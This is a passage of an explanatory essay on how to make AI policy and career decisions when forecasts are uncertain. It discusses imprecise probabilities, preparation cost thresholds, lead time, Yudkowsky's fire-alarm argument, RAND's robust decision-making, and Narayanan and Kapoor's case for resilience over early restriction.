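Spreading the probability evenly over all the possible dates doesn't help, because there is more than one way to spread it. Suppose all we know is that overcoming a limit will take between 5 and 100 years. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the chance of success within twenty years is 16 percent (15/95). But the same range also means that researchers will complete between 1 and 20 percent of the work each year on average, and they need at least 5 percent a year to finish in time. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 79 percent (15/19).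 The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a general problem for any attempt to represent complete ignorance with a single set of precise probabilities.

### Giving a range

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that weak evidence calls for a range of probabilities instead of one number, an approach called imprecise probability. Elga (2010) argues against this approach in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, but gives an example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly. Elga also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

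A range also shows how well supported an estimate is, which a single number can't do. A forecaster might put the chance of heads at 50 percent both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but the second estimate is just a guess. With ranges, the forecaster can give 50 percent for the first coin and a wide range for the second.

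A forecaster can picture the range as a committee whose members each hold an exact probability that the evidence does not rule out. For continual learning, the committee might include someone who relies on base rates and says 10 percent, the sceptic, who says 37 percent, and the optimist, who says about 60 percent, so the range is 10 to 60 percent. When new evidence arrives, every member updates. If the evidence is ten times as likely if AI overcomes the limit in time as if it doesn't, the range moves to between 53 and 94 percent.

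If a committee's opinions covered every probability from 0 to 100 percent, the same evidence would teach it nothing, because its opinions would still cover that whole range afterwards. "I have no idea", taken literally, is therefore a useless starting point. The forecaster has to exclude some probabilities, and choosing which ones is partly a matter of judgment.

Elga objects that using a range of probabilities can permit foolish decisions. He imagines someone who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10 and 80 percent and who will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 10 percent, Bet A gains $12.50 on average, but if it is 80 percent, Bet A loses $5 on average. Bet B loses money on average at 10 percent and gains at 80. If the range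 makes each bet optional, the person may refuse both. But refusing both is foolish, because accepting both guarantees a profit of $5.

The person could avoid refusing both bets by always using the middle of the range, here 45 percent. Elga replies that this brings back the false precision the range was meant to remove. Other philosophers have since found rules for using ranges that forbid refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged in a correction. But those rules give odd advice in other cases.

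The objection is a good practical warning against using a wide range as an excuse to put off one decision after another. A company might not train new video editors because AI may soon learn the job, and also not prepare to use AI because AI may not learn it soon. The company could then have nobody to edit its videos. Considering the two decisions together would avoid this, even if the range stayed just as wide.

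### When preparation is worth the cost

Many decisions do not need a precise forecast. If p is the chance that AI overcomes the limit, preparing for it saves p × loss × share of the loss avoided, on average. It is therefore worth preparing if

p > cost / (loss × share of the loss avoided)

Suppose a government could spend $1 million on retraining schemes. If AI learned to do certain jobs, the loss would be $100 million, and the schemes would prevent 20 percent of it. The schemes are worth funding if the probability of AI learning those jobs is above 1/(100 × 0.2), or 5 percent. Every committee member's estimate is above that, so the government should go ahead without waiting for them to agree. Before subtracting their cost, the schemes would save an average of $2 million if the probability is 10 percent and $12 million if it is 60 percent.

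A video editor might face a harder choice. If AI learned the job, the editor would lose the equivalent of 40 months' pay. Retraining would cost six months' pay and avoid half of that loss, so it is worthwhile if the chance of AI learning the job is above 30 percent (6/20). An estimate of 10 to 60 percent doesn't settle whether to retrain. The editor could look for better evidence about the limit, but it may be easier to find a cheaper way to prepare. An evening course that costs a week's pay and avoids a tenth of the loss has a threshold of about 6 percent, which is below the whole range.

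The other numbers in the formula can matter more than p. If the government's schemes would prevent only 1 percent of the loss, the threshold is 100 percent and they are never worthwhile. The loss also has to be an average. If overcoming the limit has only a one in ten chance of leading to the $100 million loss, the average loss is $10 million and the threshold rises to 50 percent. But retraining also helps people who lose their jobs for other reasons. If that benefit is worth $500,000, it offsets half the cost and lowers the original threshold to 2.5 percent.

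Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a particular policy would make a difference. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how AI would develop under different investment or diplomatic strategies.

### Allowing for lead time

Preparation usually does little good until it is complete. If it takes five years, the relevant chance is that of AI overcoming the limit between years five and twenty. The table gives this chance for the optimist and the sceptic, assuming that if scaling is enough, the yearly chance stays the same.

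| Years until preparation is ready | Optimist's chance that it is ready in time | Sceptic's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 37% |
| 5 | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 23% | 19% |
| 15 | 10% | 9% |

The longer the preparation takes, the less the two forecasters disagree. The optimist expects AI to overcome the limit sooner, so much of the optimist's extra probability falls in years before a slow project would be finished. For a project that takes ten years, their estimates are 23 and 19 percent, which will usually lead to the same decision, so they could stop arguing about the diagnosis.

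If a five-year project starts five years from now, it will be ready in ten years instead of five. The delay lowers the chance that it is ready in time from 40 to 23 percent by the optimist's estimate, and from 29 to 19 percent by the sceptic's.

Sarma and colleagues apply this to unemployment. Governments can wait until jobs disappear to pay extra benefits, but creating the programmes that pay them takes years of legislation and administrative work. They also concede that if AGI arrives within the next few years, as some company leaders expect, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready. This is a reason to start with measures that take months.

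### Waiting for a fire alarm

The main argument of Yudkowsky's essay is that there will be no clear sign that AGI is close, although people often propose waiting for one. The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three did not report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students reported it 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. The usual explanation is that everyone tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only calm faces.

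Yudkowsky argues that progress in AI will produce plenty of evidence that AGI is coming, but nothing that works like a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks no advance in AI will have this effect, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, much of what people learned was that chess was easier than they had thought. He also expects experts to keep feeling that AGI is far away, because they work on whatever is still difficult with the latest tools. And the date AGI arrives depends on what the leading team knows, while most experts are not on that team.

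A reader's comment under the essay shows why even a good forecaster may give no warning of a breakthrough. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 rolls, and you should still expect to need 20 more just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a breakthrough is equally likely every year, "about twenty years away" can be the right forecast every year until it happens.

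Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who feel too uncertain to act, which is to imagine that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within a certain number of years and that a certain policy was the right response. If they would then be comfortable with the policy, their hesitation comes from worry about what other people will think and has little to do with when AGI will arrive.

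Nine years later, the essay looks about half right. Its author expected people to avoid saying AGI was close, for fear of looking foolish, until the signs became obvious. That fear has clearly weakened, since the president of OpenAI has announced the "AGI era" to reporters. But experts still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, is a year away or will take decades.

The argument shows only that waiting to act until everyone can see AGI coming is a bad plan, because that moment may never come. It doesn't show that AGI is close or that any particular preparation is worth the money, and it would apply just as well if AGI were a century away.

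### Plans that work in most futures

Planners can also start from the decision instead of the forecast. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper developed a method for this, called robust decision-making, at RAND in the early 1990s while working on climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the method is meant for cases where a single best estimate is not good enough. Analysts run a computer model thousands or even millions of times with different assumptions and look for the conditions under which each plan fails. Lempert and Popper recommend actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives "no matter what future comes to pass".

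The table shows the total cost of three plans in an invented example, in millions of dollars. Each total includes the plan's spending and any loss it fails to prevent. The loss without preparation is again $100 million. A plan's regret in a given future is its total cost minus that of the best plan for that future.

| Plan | AI overcomes the limit in year 5 | In year 15 | Not within 20 years | Largest regret |
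|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| Build up steadily (costs 5) | 85 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Crash programme (costs 30) | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |

Building up steadily is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it is close to the best in the other two. It has the lowest average cost as long as the chance of the first future is below 62 percent and the chance of the third is below 75 percent. The optimist's and the sceptic's estimates are both well within those bounds. For the committee member who gives the limit only a 10 percent chance of being overcome, the choice between building up steadily and doing nothing is close.

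So the planners still need some idea of the probabilities, but only enough to know which side of a boundary they are on. They also have to decide which futures to include, since "no matter what future comes to pass" covers only the futures the analysts thought worth including. If someone added a future in which the loss was $10 billion, it would dominate the regrets, and the crash programme would come out best.

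RAND's 2026 report on AGI, by Sarma and colleagues, similarly suggests using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report separates policies that make sense under any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, from those that depend on a particular timeline. A wait-and-see approach to retraining workers, for example, makes sense only if change will be slow.

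Sarma and colleagues also want decision-makers to agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. Two of their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and people will dispute what it means when AI crosses one.

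Their first example shows the difficulty, because it doesn't specify a success rate. If current trends continue, AI could complete month-long projects sometime between 2027 and the early 2030s, depending on the success rate required and whose tasks count, and officials who wanted to delay could always choose the latest date. A trigger that only requires a review is easier to agree on, but also easier to ignore. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks expected to stay difficult for years, without any single milestone dramatically changing policy.

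### The case against acting early

Acting too early also does harm, which is harder to see partly because nobody can count inventions that never happened. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't, limits on AI tools that people use for defence, and research that isn't done because of the rules. In the government's example, the threshold was 5 percent because the only cost was $1 million of spending. If the policy also did $10 million of harm by keeping useful products off the market, the threshold would be 55 percent (11/20), which is near the top of the committee's range.

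The formula also gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. For a loss of $1 trillion, with all else unchanged, the $1 million policy would be worthwhile if p were above 1 in 200,000, so almost any precaution would pass. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities, and someone could just as easily claim that the policy itself has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster of the same size. When the chances are this small, we often don't know whether a policy makes things better or worse. This is a good reason to distrust some arguments about catastrophes, but it doesn't justify ignoring a limit that has a 10 to 60 percent chance of being overcome.

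In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) go further and reject the use of such probabilities in AI policy. They argue that the estimates are personal judgments, often differing by orders of magnitude, because AI risk has neither useful precedents nor precise models. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. They also think that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

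Their alternative is resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm when it occurs. Many of the measures they recommend would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of accidents, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these are hard to enforce and leave society exposed if a single safeguard fails.

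In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention drastic if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where controls have been very costly but have partly worked because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore give governments a few months, which they would have to use to strengthen their defences anyway.

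Judging by the lead-time table, a few months may be enough to fix security holes in important software, but they are far too short to rebuild a country's defences against pandemics. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also admit that governments have not invested much in resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate while a ban needs only one decision. A cruder policy that governments carry out may therefore protect people more than a good one they keep failing to carry out.

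Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities is also stronger for catastrophes than for the limits discussed here. There are records of how long earlier limits lasted, and forecasts are often precise enough to compare with a threshold, even though forecasters disagree by tens of percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, which is hard to do without some kind of forecast.

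The two sides agree on a good deal of policy. RAND's list of policies that make sense under any timeline overlaps heavily with the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, rejects their view of AI but says that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that slowing the development of defences would be especially dangerous if AI is going to be unusually powerful.

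The main disagreement is over measures that would help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing powerful models for anyone to download, because this spreads power and helps defenders, but they admit that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government can repeal a restriction, but a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, which seems to favour restricting first and relaxing later. They would reply that governments rarely give up powers once they have them, though their main example supports both sides. The United States restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually lifted those restrictions, but only after court rulings and executive action, and encryption later became the basis of online banking.
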